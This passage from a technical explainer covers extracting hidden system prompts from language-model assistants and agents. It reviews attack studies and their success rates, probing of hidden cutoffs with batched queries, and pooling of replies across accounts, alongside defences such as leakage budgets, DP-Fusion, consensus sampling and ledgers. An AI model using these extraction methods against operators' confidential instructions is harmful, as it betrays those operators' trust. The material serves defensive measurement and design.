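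The researchers didn't know the true prompts of most of these models, so they judged the extracted texts by their consistency. They measured how similar the texts were when the agent repeated a tactic and when it switched tactics, and counted an average similarity of at least 0.7 as a success. In tests with known prompts, consistency correlated with similarity to the true prompt at 0.94.

That is good evidence that agreement goes with accuracy when there is a prompt to find. It is much weaker evidence for a model that has no hidden instruction, or only a very short one, and gives the same account of its training every time. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of them never gave the right one, so a model can be consistently wrong. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that consistency measures agreement, not accuracy.

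"Success on all 41" also overstates the quality of the extractions. Only 2% were verbatim, 29% contained detailed rules, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless. An attacker could have written most of the content in this last group without sending a query, so it may represent almost no leakage.

The most convincing results come from products whose prompts are public. The similarity between the extracted and true prompts was 0.89 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI.

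Applications that developers build on these models nearly always have a hidden instruction. Yang and colleagues found that 1,064 of the 1,200 applications they tested (88.7%) leaked it, with rates from 81.0% to 93.5% across the six platforms. When they couldn't reach a developer to confirm a leak, they repeated the query ten times and counted a leak only if the same content appeared at least seven times and two reviewers agreed.

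This rule also relies on consistency, but it can miss leaks. An application that reveals its prompt half the time would satisfy the rule only 17% of the time, even though an attacker could ask again.

Extraction gets harder as products become more complex. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried a simple attack on GPT-4o with system prompts ranging from about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. The attack's scores fell steadily as the prompts grew. The researchers also attacked six agents that operate a phone, browser or computer. The agents' reasoning is hidden, so the attacker sees only their on-screen actions, including any text they type.

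The paper's new attack rebuilds the prompt section by section and uses the gaps in each draft to choose the next query. It recovered between 4% and 77% of the important terms in the agents' prompts. Five older attacks recovered none of them in most cases.

### What similarity scores miss

Suppose the shop's prompt says "Never refund more than 450 dollars without asking a manager". One attacker reconstructs the same sentence with 400 in place of 450. Another produces "Check with a manager before paying back over 450 dollars".

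Exact match rejects both, although the second reveals the whole rule. Exact match also becomes useless for long texts. If an inverter gets each token right 98% of the time, independently, it recovers 60% of 25-token prompts exactly but only 0.2% of 300-token prompts.

ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, gives the sentence with the wrong ceiling a score of 0.90 out of 1 and the correct paraphrase 0.20. Li and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the true prompt tells an agent to read a calendar and summarize upcoming meetings. A version that tells the agent to refuse to do this scores 84 out of 100, while a correct version in a different format scores 27.

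Embedding similarity handles paraphrases better, but it mostly reflects the topic. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the target was a warehouse assistant's prompt. One attack obtained only the assistant's standard report form, filled in with "N/A" and a note that it couldn't help. This scored 82.9, while a reconstruction with nearly all the rules scored 85.2. On one phone agent, an attack that recovered none of the important terms still scored 74.

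Percentage changes in similarity are hard to interpret because unrelated texts don't score zero. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on four models, telling the model not to reveal its prompt cut average similarity by 6.0%, from 0.719 to 0.676. A longer instruction that described the attacker's tactics cut it by 18.4%, to 0.587. But if an unrelated prompt would score 0.4, the longer instruction removed 41% of the similarity that was due to the attack. Nazir and colleagues left embedding similarity out of their results because nearly every method scored so high on it.

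Model judges can recognize a paraphrase and notice a reversed meaning, but one overall verdict on a long prompt can easily miss a wrong number, and the result depends on the judge. In Ye and colleagues' tests on system prompts, the judge scored their method 94.2 and an older one 79.2, while the embedding similarities were 92.8 and 91.4, so at least one of these measures poorly reflects how different the reconstructions were.

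Li and colleagues propose counting how many of the prompt's important terms, such as tool names and constraints, appear in the reconstruction. This gives no credit for filler words, but it doesn't penalize invented content. The warehouse reconstruction scored 100% even though it added duties that aren't in the real prompt, such as regulatory compliance.

The choice of measure can decide whether a defense seems to work. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, count an extraction as successful only if its embedding similarity is at least 0.9. The table compares results with and without an instruction not to reveal the prompt:

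| Study | Models | Measure | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4.1 | Share of extractions with similarity of at least 0.9 | 29–99% | 0% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Four models from early 2026 or before | Average similarity | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | Average similarity | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | Share of important terms recovered | 50% | 15% |

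The studies used different attacks and models, which may explain some of the disagreement. But the last two rows describe the same attack on the same model, and the defense cuts one measure by 11% and the other by 71%. The first row's score of 0% could also occur with substantial leakage, because an extraction with a similarity of 0.89 counts as a failure.

Stronger defenses can make ordinary replies much worse. Yang and colleagues tested several defenses on three small open-weight models, with a judge that rated leakage from 1 to 10. Defenses that only changed the prompt's wording left leakage at 5.3–7.1. Replacing the readable prompt with learned vectors cut leakage to 1.1–2.0, but the quality of ordinary replies fell from 6.0–7.6 to 4.0–5.3.

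Researchers can also score a reconstruction by how much it helps an attacker. Li and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o follow planted commands, which worked 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and 77% of the time with one from their attack. But the commands were also worded differently in the two conditions. Even extractions that contained fewer than 1% of the important terms appeared to raise the success rate to 41%, so the new wording may account for much of the increase.

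### Converting a reconstruction to bits

None of these scores accounts for what the attacker could have guessed in advance. One way to correct for this is to measure how much the reconstruction helps predict the true prompt.

The tester chooses a reference language model, which can calculate the probability r(x) of any text x by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A compression program that uses these probabilities can store the text in about −log₂ r(x) bits. This is the text's code length, and it is short for stock phrases and long for surprising details. The tester calculates the true prompt's code length twice, once without help and once with the reconstruction x̂ in the reference model's context. The saving is

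$$G=\big[-\log_2 r(x)\big]-\big[-\log_2 r(x\mid\hat x)\big]=\log_2\frac{r(x\mid\hat x)}{r(x)}.$$

Ye and colleagues use a closely related quantity, the average number of bits per prompt token given the reply, to study how well GPT-2 can infer prompts from replies.

For example, if the shop's prompt had a code length of 400 bits, and this fell to 60 bits once the reference model was given the reconstruction, the reduction would be 340 bits, or 85%.

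The remaining 60 bits may still include the secrets that matter most. If a reconstruction reveals neither the random six-digit staff code (about 20 bits) nor the refund ceiling (4 bits), the other 36 bits could cover only small choices of wording. The tester can check this by adding up the code lengths of the tokens in each passage. Because code length measures wording, a correct paraphrase of a rule may save fewer bits than a near copy with the wrong ceiling. A gain function that scores each rule separately is better for rules.

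The 340 bits are an estimate of the leakage, not a bound. For prompts drawn at random from some source, write L for the average code length without help and L′ for the average with the reconstruction. The average saving is then

$$L-L'=I(X;\hat X)+\big[L-H(X)\big]-\big[L'-H(X\mid\hat X)\big].$$

Both brackets are at least zero, because no code can be shorter on average than the entropy. If the reference model is bad at predicting prompts of this kind, the first bracket is large and makes the estimate too high. Suppose the shop's developer starts every prompt from a public template that the attacker knows but the reference model doesn't. The attacker might then have only 100 bits of uncertainty about the prompt, so the prompt couldn't leak 340 bits. The estimate is too low when the second bracket is large, which happens if the reference model makes poor use of the reconstruction.

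The tester can remove some of the first error by running a control in which the reference model gets a reconstruction of a different prompt. This reconstruction shows the model what such texts look like but contains nothing about the hidden prompt. If it alone shortens the code from 400 to 310 bits, a better estimate of the leakage is 250 bits.

The calculation does give a bound if the tester generates the prompts by a random procedure with known entropy, such as filling in a template from fixed lists. The reference model then acts as a decoder, and H(X) − L′ is a lower bound on mutual information by the same inequality as for planted secrets. The bound applies to the average over many prompts, within sampling error, and not to any single prompt.

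Picking the best reconstruction can also inflate the figure. In some tests, Zheng and colleagues report the best of three, five or ten attempts, judged against the true prompt, but an attacker wouldn't know which attempt was best. Identifying one attempt out of ten takes up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the tester should subtract that from the saving. This correction is small for a whole prompt but large for a 4-bit refund ceiling.

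### Reconstructions and membership tests compared

Code lengths make it possible to compare reconstructions with membership tests:

| | Membership test | Inversion | Direct extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Whether a known text is present | The wording of an unknown text | The wording of an unknown text |
| Prior | The chance that the text is present, often set at 50% | How predictable such prompts are | How predictable such prompts are |
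| What the attacker observes | Replies, sometimes with token probabilities | Ordinary replies or their token probabilities | Replies that state or describe the prompt |
| Queries | From one to about one per word of the text | One to 64 replies, or many thousands of queries to work out token probabilities | Often one, up to 20 attempts in *Just Ask* |
| Bits | At most 1 (about 0.4 bits of min-entropy leakage for one reply in the memory test) | Up to the prompt's whole entropy (an estimated 250 to 340 bits in the invented example) | Up to the prompt's whole entropy |

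An attacker can also reconstruct most of the prompt and then use membership tests to choose among the few versions that remain, such as one for each possible refund ceiling.

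## Setting and enforcing a leakage budget

Tests cover only the attacks that someone tried, so they can show that a system exceeds its leakage budget but can't prove that it stays within it. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether a stored memory is in the context, and the operator wants to keep that chance at or below 55% after the attack. The budget is then log₂(0.55/0.50), or about 0.14 bits. The memory test on Claude Opus 4.6 extracted 0.40 bits from a single reply, so Opus exceeds this budget.

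A leakage budget is a cap, chosen in advance, on the total leakage across all the replies an attacker can collect. To enforce it, the operator needs an upper bound on leakage that holds for every attack, known or unknown. Such bounds come from how the system produces its replies.

### From a tolerated risk to a budget

A blind guess at the shop's random six-digit staff code is right one time in a million. Suppose the operator accepts a chance of at most r = 0.001 that an attacker who has seen all the replies guesses the code in one try.

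With maximal leakage, the conversion takes one step. As Issa and colleagues define it, maximal leakage limits the factor by which replies can raise the chance of guessing anything. The budget is therefore the logarithm of the factor that the operator can tolerate:

$$L_{\max}\le\ln\frac{r}{V(S)}=\ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001}=\ln 1000\approx 6.9\text{ nats},$$

or 9.97 bits. If the attacker gets ten tries before a lockout, the starting chance is already 1 in 100,000, which leaves ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If staff choose their own codes and one in a thousand picks the same favorite, the starting chance equals the tolerated one and the budget is zero.

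Some systems instead limit relative entropy, which measures how far the secret shifts the replies on average. Let P(y) be the probability of transcript y when the model has the secret, and Q(y) its probability in a reference process that runs without it. The relative entropy is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

To turn a guessing chance into a limit on D, reduce each transcript to one yes/no fact, whether the attacker's guess was right. Discarding detail can't increase relative entropy. With m equally likely codes, the guess is right with probability 1/m in the reference process, and the operator tolerates r in the real one. A budget β therefore guarantees the target only if

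$$\beta\le r\ln(rm)+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-1/m}.$$

For the staff code, the two terms are 0.0069 and −0.0010, so the budget is about 0.006 nats. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, give this rule and the same example. The table compares the two kinds of budget for other tolerated risks:

| Tolerated chance of guessing the code | Relative-entropy budget | Maximal-leakage budget |
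|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.2 nats |
| 10% | 1.06 nats | 11.5 nats |
| 50% | 6.2 nats | 13.1 nats |
| 100% | 13.8 nats | 13.8 nats |

The relative-entropy budget has to be so small because relative entropy is an average, and rare leaks add little to it. For example, an assistant might end every conversation with a six-digit number, which is the real code one time in a thousand and a random wrong one otherwise. An attacker who guesses that number is right 0.1% of the time, yet the relative entropy is just 0.006 nats. A larger budget would let the real code appear more often, in up to 55% of conversations at 6.9 nats.

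A budget small enough to prevent this also rules out leaks that the operator could accept. If the assistant always reveals the first three digits and nothing else, the attacker's chance is 1 in 1,000, exactly the tolerated risk. But the relative entropy is 6.9 nats, more than a thousand times its budget. Maximal leakage is also 6.9 nats, which just fits the budget for maximal leakage.

Leakage adds up over queries, so the operator divides the budget by the number of replies an attacker could collect. An equal split over 1,000 replies allows each a maximal leakage of 0.0069 nats, or a relative entropy of about six millionths of a nat. The shares can be unequal, but each reply must stay within its share regardless of what came before. Saeidian and colleagues prove that caps on pointwise leakage also add up when later queries depend on earlier replies. If the guarantee allows each reply a 1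 in 10,000 chance of exceeding its cap, the chance that at least one of 1,000 replies does so can reach 9.5%.

### Restricting the output

The simplest way to enforce a budget is to limit the set of replies the assistant can send. Issa and colleagues prove that the maximal leakage of a reply is at most the logarithm of the number of possible replies. If an assistant that sorts complaints can return only one of five labels, each reply leaks at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, whatever the question or hidden instruction.

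Twenty replies leak at most 46.4 bits. If the secret is a random 128-bit key, the attacker's chance of guessing it is still below 1 in 2^81. The six-digit code holds only 19.9 bits, so it runs out of protection quickly:

| Labels received | The chance of guessing the code is at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% |
| 4 | 0.06% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 39% |
| 9 or more | No limit |

An operator who tolerates 0.1% would have to stop after four labels, or after nine yes/no answers. For a refund ceiling with 16 possible values, the bound no longer rules anything out after two labels.

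The label count has to include every response the attacker can distinguish. An error message or an apology counts as a sixth label, and returning token probabilities with the label would invalidate the bound.

Adding noise makes a leakage budget last longer, but with a large loss of accuracy. If a yes/no answer is right only 60% of the time, its maximal leakage falls from 1 bit to 0.26 bits. The budget for the staff code then lasts for 37 answers instead of nine, but the service is wrong 40% of the time. In a model of encrypted communication, Issa and colleagues found that coarser outputs protect better than noise added independently to each part of a message. A shop may likewise do better with fewer labels than with unreliable ones.

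The same bound is too loose to be useful for free text. A 20-word reply from a 1,000-word vocabulary can carry up to 199 bits, more than the entire 128-bit key. The bound is correct, since a model could in principle encode the key in its choice of words, but it doesn't rule out anything the operator is worried about. An assistant that picks from 1,000 prewritten answers falls in between, at up to 9.97 bits per reply. One such reply would use up the budget for the staff code.

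### Blending with a reply written without the secret

To protect free text, an operator can run the model both with and without the secret and keep the reply probabilities close to those of the run without it. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FUSION*, do this for one token at a time. Their main application is rewriting documents that contain personal details, but the method works on any marked text in a model's context:

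1. Mark the sensitive words and sort them into groups, such as names, dates and codes.
2. Make a public copy of the context in which placeholders of the same length replace all the sensitive words.
3. Run the model on the public copy to get its probabilities for the next token. Run it again for each group, with only that group's words restored.
4. For each group, mix the two sets of probabilities, giving the private set a weight λ between 0 and 1. Use the largest λ that keeps the mixture within a fixed distance of the public probabilities.
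5. Average the mixtures for all the groups, draw the next token from the result, and repeat from step 3.

The distance is the Rényi divergence of order 2, ln Σ P(x)²/Q(x) for probabilities P and Q. It penalizes large increases in a token's probability more heavily than relative entropy does. The method checks it in both directions, P to Q and Q to P. The distance never falls as λ rises, so a simple search finds the right λ.

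Suppose the shop's assistant is about to state its refund ceiling, which is the only sensitive group. The model gives "450" a probability of 5% without the secret and 90% with it. At a distance of 0.10, the loosest setting in Thareja and colleagues' document-rewriting experiments, λ is 0.083 and the probability rises from 5% to only 12%. At 0.01, their strictest setting, it rises to 7%.

This happens again at every token, so the formal guarantee weakens as the text gets longer. If c is the permitted distance, G the number of groups and T the number of tokens, each group has a differential-privacy guarantee of

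$$\varepsilon=T\ln\!\left(1+\frac{e^{2c}-1}{G}\right)+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Here T must include every token the attacker can collect across all replies, not just those in one reply. Thareja and colleagues report ε between 16 and 66 for texts of up to 900 tokens. Even ε = 16 allows the probability of a text to increase nine-million-fold, which gives a six-digit code no protection. At their δ of 0.001, the last term alone is 6.9 nats, as much as the whole maximal-leakage budget for the code.

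In practice, the attacks they tried did far worse than the guarantee allows. They had Qwen 2.5 7B paraphrase European human-rights judgments, then gave an attacker everything except one group of sensitive words, along with five candidates for those words. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Perplexity measures how surprising the original document is under each method, with 1 meaning no surprise:

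| Method | Perplexity | Best attack picks the right candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase with the sensitive words visible | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Paraphrase with the sensitive words deleted | 1.46 | 29.0% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.459 | 27.3% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.426 | 29.3% |

DP-Fusion and deleting the sensitive words both block most of the leakage. The published success rates are consistent with about 300 trials per method, so the differences between the last three rows could be due to chance. DP-Fusion's gain in text quality over deletion is also small. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, rated the loosest setting as keeping more of the original information in 56% of comparisons. Thareja and colleagues report a larger advantage on medical texts, which contain more sensitive words.

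For each token, the method runs the model once on the public copy and once for each group, though the runs can happen in parallel. It protects only marked words, and an off-the-shelf tagger missed 3.9% of the words it should have marked in the judgments. The operator of a shop assistant could mark the staff code by hand, but would also have to find every other passage that hints at it.

### Consensus sampling

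*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares whole replies instead of tokens. Its algorithm is designed to combine several models, some of which might be untrustworthy, while preventing any untrustworthy one from putting hidden messages in the output. The algorithm also applies to a hidden instruction if the models are two copies of the same model, one with the secret in its prompt and one without. The paper does not test this use, but its proofs cover it.

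In each round, the system picks one of the two copies at random and has it draft a reply y. It then calculates how likely each copy was to write that draft, and sends it with probability

$$\frac{\min\{p_{\text{with}}(y),\,p_{\text{without}}(y)\}}{\tfrac12\,[\,p_{\text{with}}(y)+p_{\text{without}}(y)\,]}.$$

The system always sends a draft that both copies were equally likely to write, but if the copy with the secret was nine times as likely to write it, the system sends it 20% of the time. The copy without the secret would almost never write a draft that states the staff code, so the system almost never sends one. After R rounds without sending a draft, the system sends a fixed refusal.

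The chance of sending a particular reply y in any one round is the smaller of its two probabilities, which is at most p_without(y). Over R rounds, it is at most R times that, whatever the secret is. The refusal has a probability of at most 1. Putting both into the formula for maximal leakage gives

$$L_{\max}\le\log_2\Big(1+\sum_y R\,p_{\text{without}}(y)\Big)=\log_2(R+1).$$

With R = 4, a reply of any length leaks at most 2.32 bits, the same as one of five labels. The limits match because, as Kalai and colleagues show, the algorithm is equivalent to writing R drafts without the secret and then using the secret only to choose which draft to send or whether to refuse. Four drafts and a refusal make five options. The budget for the staff code therefore lasts four replies with R = 4, or nine with R = 1.

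The drawback is that the system sometimes refuses to reply. It refuses with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the overlap between the two copies, calculated by adding up the smaller of their two probabilities for every possible reply. With R = 4, the system refuses 6% of the time if the overlap is 0.5 and 96% of the time if it is 0.01. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between independently trained language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the text. Two copies of one model should overlap much more on questions unrelated to the secret, but they may hardly overlap on questions that depend on it. An instruction meant to change the replies would therefore mostly produce refusals.

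Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on image generation, with two ordinary sources and one that hid a 20-digit number in its images. Across 30 prompts, the system never returned an image with a hidden number. It refused 37% of the time with one round and never with four. They describe this as a sanity check. With so few prompts, the true rate of returning a hidden number could still be about 12%, as could the rate of refusing with four rounds. The method also requires up to R complete drafts per reply, and the system can't show the user any part of a draft before accepting it.

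### Keeping a running ledger

Dividing the budget equally among replies wastes some of it on replies that have nothing to do with the secret. A ledger instead deducts from the budget according to how much each reply depends on the secret, and stops using the secret when the budget runs out. Yuan and colleagues built a ledger into ADLER, a system for people who want a cloud model's help with a private document without uploading it. A small model on the user's device reads the document. The cloud model receives only a public view the user has approved, such as the question alone or a copy with the numbers masked.

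ADLER first makes sure that the cloud provider learns only what the answer reveals. Some existing designs reveal more. In speculative decoding, the small model drafts the next few words and the large one accepts or rejects them, so the provider also sees the rejected drafts. In ADLER, the cloud model sends its most likely continuation and token probabilities to the device, which chooses every word and sends back only the answer so far.

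The ledger then limits what the answer can reveal. For each token, the device starts from public probabilities based on the cloud's reply. It raises the probabilities of tokens that the document supports and lowers the rest. The charge is the relative entropy between the adjusted probabilities μ and the public ones p:

$$\text{charge}=\sum_x \mu(x)\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Raising one word's probability from 5% to 90% uses 2.4 nats of the budget, whether or not the device then draws that word. A budget of 4 nats therefore allows one such increase but not two. The device always makes the largest adjustment that the remaining budget allows, and uses the public probabilities once the budget runs out.

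Yuan and colleagues prove that the whole exchange then has a relative entropy of at most β from a reference process that never consults the document, even if the cloud is malicious. Mutual information is also at most β, and the chance of guessing correctly obeys the inequality derived earlier for relative entropy. For a six-digit code, a budget of 4 nats limits that chance to 34%.

They checked this with random six-digit codes planted in 96 documents, half of which came with a question asking for the code:

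| Method | Code in the answer | Code in other messages to the cloud | Guaranteed limit on guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding with private drafts | 0 of 48 | 5 of 48 | None |
| ADLER, no budget | 46 of 48 | 0 of 48 | None |
| ADLER, 16 nats | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | None |
| ADLER, 4 nats | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 34% |

Speculative decoding would have passed a check that looked only at the answers. ADLER showed no leaks at a budget of 16 nats, but the budget doesn't guarantee that result, because the code holds only 13.8 nats and could leak in full without exceeding it. With no leaks in 48 trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as 6%.

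The budget costs a lot of accuracy when the answer has to use the secret repeatedly. On GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, Yuan and colleagues treated every number as private:

| Method | Correct with a 0.5-billion-parameter device model | Correct with a 1.5-billion-parameter device model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone, numbers masked | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Device model alone | 41.0% | 67.0% |
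| ADLER, 16 nats | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| ADLER, no budget | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| Cloud writes a program, device runs it | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Full problem uploaded | 91.8% | 91.8% |

With a 16-nat budget, ADLER does far worse than the device model alone, which sends nothing to the cloud. Without a budget, the step-by-step solutions leak an average of 72 nats with the smaller device model and 52 with the larger, so a 16-nat budget would run out early in the solution. In a separate run with the smaller model, ADLER recovered about two-thirds of the gain with a 64-nat budget.

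Short answers use less of the leakage budget. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, a 16-nat budget kept nearly all of the improvement over using the cloud model alone. But no budget in these experiments was both small enough to protect a six-digit code well and large enough for the document to be of much use.

### When the attacker is the user

ADLER protects a user's document from a cloud provider, whereas a hidden instruction is the operator's secret and the attacker is the person reading the answers.

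ADLER's protection against rejected drafts no longer matters much, because the drafts stay on the operator's server. Limiting leakage therefore depends entirely on the ledger. The ledger is also easier to build, since the operator can run the same large model with and without the secret and deduct the difference from the budget. The proof still holds as long as the user's messages depend on the secret only through earlier replies.

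In ADLER, the secret's owner also decides how many questions to ask. Yuan and colleagues say that budgets add up across answers and that the ledger should therefore cover the whole document. A chatbot operator doesn't control the number of questions, so the ledger for a secret has to carry over from one conversation to the next. If it resets with every new chat, an attacker can get a fresh budget by opening another one.

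When the ledger is empty, ADLER's user gets a less accurate answer, whereas a shop assistant would behave as if the secret part of its instruction had disappeared. An attacker could cause this deliberately by asking enough questions. If the secret part is a rule for when to pass a complaint to a human, the assistant would stop doing so. A ledger therefore suits only secrets that the assistant can do without, not rules that it reveals by obeying them.

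For GSM8K, the cloud model wrote a program without seeing the numbers, and the device ran it on the real ones. A shop can likewise have ordinary software check a staff code that the model never reads. Each check reveals only whether the attempt was right, and a lockout can limit the number of attempts.

### What breaks the accounting

An attacker can pool replies from several accounts, so a per-account budget doesn't cap the total leakage about the secret. Suppose the shop allows each account 1 bit of maximal leakage about the staff code. Ten accounts together can raise the chance of guessing the code by a factor of 1,024, which already exceeds the tolerated risk. With twenty accounts, the bound no longer limits that chance at all. The operator has to estimate how many accounts one attacker could control and divide the total budget among them. Fifty accounts with twenty messages each would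 leave 0.0069 nats per reply.

Drawing a separate random code for each account helps, because replies about one code then reveal nothing about another. But an attacker who would settle for any account's code gets more chances. If the risk for each of 1,000 accounts is limited to 0.1%, the chance of guessing at least one code can still reach 63%. A refund ceiling that applies to every customer can't be randomized by account.

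An attacker can also learn from replies to other people. Customers post conversations online or send them to friends, and none of those replies count toward the attacker's message limit. If the product lets a second user continue a shared conversation, that user starts with everything the first one learned. The safest ledger counts every reply to anyone against the budget, though honest customers of a busy shop might then use it up within hours. Stored answers use less of the budget, since the operator has to count a reply only once if it sends everyone the same text.

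Reply times can also leak information. Yuan and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantee because the time the device needs may depend on the document. Issa and colleagues mention an attack on SSH, a program for controlling remote computers, in which keystroke timing shrank the search for a password by a factor of at least 250. This is a leak of about 8 bits from data that contained no readable text. Consensus sampling has a similar weakness, since the length of the rejected drafts can depend on the secret and affects how long the user waits. The operator can send all replies after the same fixed delay, but then every customer waits as long as the slowest reply takes.

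Finally, an operator may restart a budget too soon. Saeidian and colleagues cite a study of Apple's data collection, which used a small privacy budget for each item of data but could total as much as 16 in a day. Suppose the shop gives the staff code a new budget of 6.9 nats every month. Each month's replies can multiply the attacker's chance of guessing the code by 1,000, so after two months the bound no longer rules out the attacker knowing it for certain. Rewriting the rest of the prompt or switching to a newer model doesn't erase what the attacker already knows. The operator can safely start a new budget only with a new secret, drawn independently of the old one. Raising the refund ceiling by 50 dollars would not be enough, because anyone who knew the old ceiling could probably guess the new one.

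## Writing a confidentiality claim that the evidence supports

An operator who has measured leakage or enforced a budget usually has to report the result to someone, such as a business customer, an auditor or the company's security team. A bare figure like "0.4 bits" is not enough, because it could describe a harmless leak or a serious one.

Differential privacy has the same problem. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. In response, NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), which sets out the factors to consider when judging such a promise. A claim about a hidden instruction also depends on several factors and should state them all.

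### The parts of a claim

| Part | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Secret | The exact fact to protect, and its possible values |
| Prior | What the attacker believes beforehand |
| View | Everything the attacker can observe, including any token probabilities, reasoning, tool activity and reply times |
| Queries and accounts | The most replies one attacker could collect, over all accounts and for as long as the secret is in use |
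| Measure | Guessing probability, g-leakage, maximal leakage or another named measure |
| Figure | The attacker's chance of success before and after the replies, with a confidence interval if it comes from a test |
| Status | An upper bound by construction, or the best result of the attacks tested |
| Versions | The model, prompt and settings, with the date |

A confidentiality claim can say that "at most" a certain amount of the hidden instruction leaks only if that amount is an upper bound by construction, because someone might find a better attack than the ones tested.

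Here is a well-formed claim, based on the invented test of four-digit codes in the worked example on estimation:

> The hidden instruction contains a random four-digit code. Our best attack used only the text of ten replies, each from a new conversation. With one guess per code, it succeeded for 12 of 100 test codes (95% interval 6.4% to 20.0%). A blind guess succeeds 0.01% of the time. The number of accounts makes no difference to this attack. We tested the November 2026 versions of the model and prompt. Other attacks, or more replies, may succeed more often.

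This is a good claim, even though it is bad news for the operator, because a reader can see from it that ten replies are already too many and that locking the account after one wrong code wouldn't solve the problem.

The next claim sounds much better and is worth much less:

> Our system prompt cannot be extracted. Our security team made 5,000 attempts and found no leaks.

The claim doesn't include a definition of a leak. If the team searched only for exact copies of the prompt, they could have missed a paraphrase of every rule in it. The claim also omits what the attackers could see and how many queries made up an attempt.

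If each attempt was a single message, finding no leaks in 5,000 attempts is consistent with a true leak rate of 0.06% per message. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 similar messages would have a 45% chance of getting at least one leak. No number of failed attempts can show that a prompt "cannot be extracted", because that is a claim about every possible attack.

### A support assistant with three secrets

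Suppose the shop is preparing a new support assistant. The draft prompt is 300 words long and includes an access key for the payment system and a refund ceiling. The ceiling is a multiple of 50 dollars from 50 to 1,000, with all 20 values equally likely. The shop wants to keep the key, the ceiling and the wording of the prompt secret.

The key is the easy case because the model never needs to read it. As OWASP advises, the shop can keep it in ordinary server software, which makes payments when the assistant requests them. The probability of each reply then doesn't depend on the key, so the column maxima in the formula for maximal leakage add up to 1, and the leakage is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

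This is an upper bound by construction. It holds for any model and any number of queries or accounts, as long as the server software never passes the key back to the model, for example in an error message. The bound covers only what the replies reveal about the key. An attacker might still persuade the assistant to request a payment it shouldn't, so the server has to check each payment itself.

Keeping keys out of prompts seems to be common practice among larger vendors. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, studied 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed. An automated scanner flagged four files for possible secrets, but none of the four contained a credential. (A scanner can miss things, and they don't report checking the other files by hand.)

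The refund ceiling is harder to protect because the assistant has to act on it. With 20 possible values, it holds 4.32 bits. A yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit, so four answers can't always be enough. Five accurate ones are. If the ceiling is 450 dollars, the questions might go like this:

| Refund the attacker asks about | Answer | Ceilings still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 550 dollars | No | 50 to 500 (10 values) |
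| 300 dollars | Yes | 300 to 500 (5 values) |
| 400 dollars | Yes | 400 to 500 (3 values) |
| 450 dollars | Yes | 450 or 500 |
| 500 dollars | No | 450 |

One message may be enough if the assistant will answer for a whole list of amounts at once. Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Daydreaming* to find hidden cutoffs in AI agents. They send a batch of routine cases that differ in one number and look for the point where the decisions change. A reply to such a list can show any of 20 patterns, so it can carry all 4.32 bits.

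The shop could slow attackers down by having the assistant discuss only real orders, one at a time, so that each question would require a purchase of the right size. But customers can share what they learn, so the shop should assume that anyone who wants to know the ceiling can find it. The shop should choose a ceiling it wouldn't mind customers knowing and have the payment system enforce it.

### Why obeying a rule reveals it

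The ceiling leaks because the assistant obeys it, and the same is true of any rule that changes what customers see. Suppose a rule either allows or forbids something. When a customer asks about it, the assistant gives the answer that the rule requires with probability *a*, which is at least 1/2 and is the same for both versions of the rule. The column maxima are then *a* and *a*, so

$$L_{\max}=\log_2(2a).$$

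The leakage is zero only if *a* is 1/2, meaning the assistant ignores the rule. If the assistant always obeys, one answer leaks 1 bit, which is the whole secret. So a leakage budget of zero rules out full obedience.

A compromise between useful answers and secrecy does little good if attackers can repeat the question. Suppose an attacker starts with a 50% chance of guessing the shop's rule, and the shop wants to keep that chance from exceeding 55% after 20 answers. If errors are independent, each answer can be right only about 51% of the time, which is too unreliable to help customers. If attackers can ask unlimited questions, any accuracy above 50% eventually reveals the rule, which follows from Taylor and colleagues' theorem.

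The limit applies only to behavior that the attacker can observe. For example, an assistant can follow a rule for labeling complaints in the shop's own records without revealing anything to customers, as long as the labels don't affect its replies.

### Is it enough to keep the wording private?

The shop might try to protect only the wording of its rules and accept that customers will learn the rules themselves. In principle, the wording can stay private even when customers know every rule. Tsai and colleagues prove that if two equally likely hidden texts always lead to the same behavior, no attacker can identify the right one more than half the time.

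For example, suppose ten sentences in the shop's prompt could each have been phrased in two equally likely ways, and the choice never affects a reply. The prompt then has 1,024 possible texts, and an attacker who knows every rule still has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the right one.

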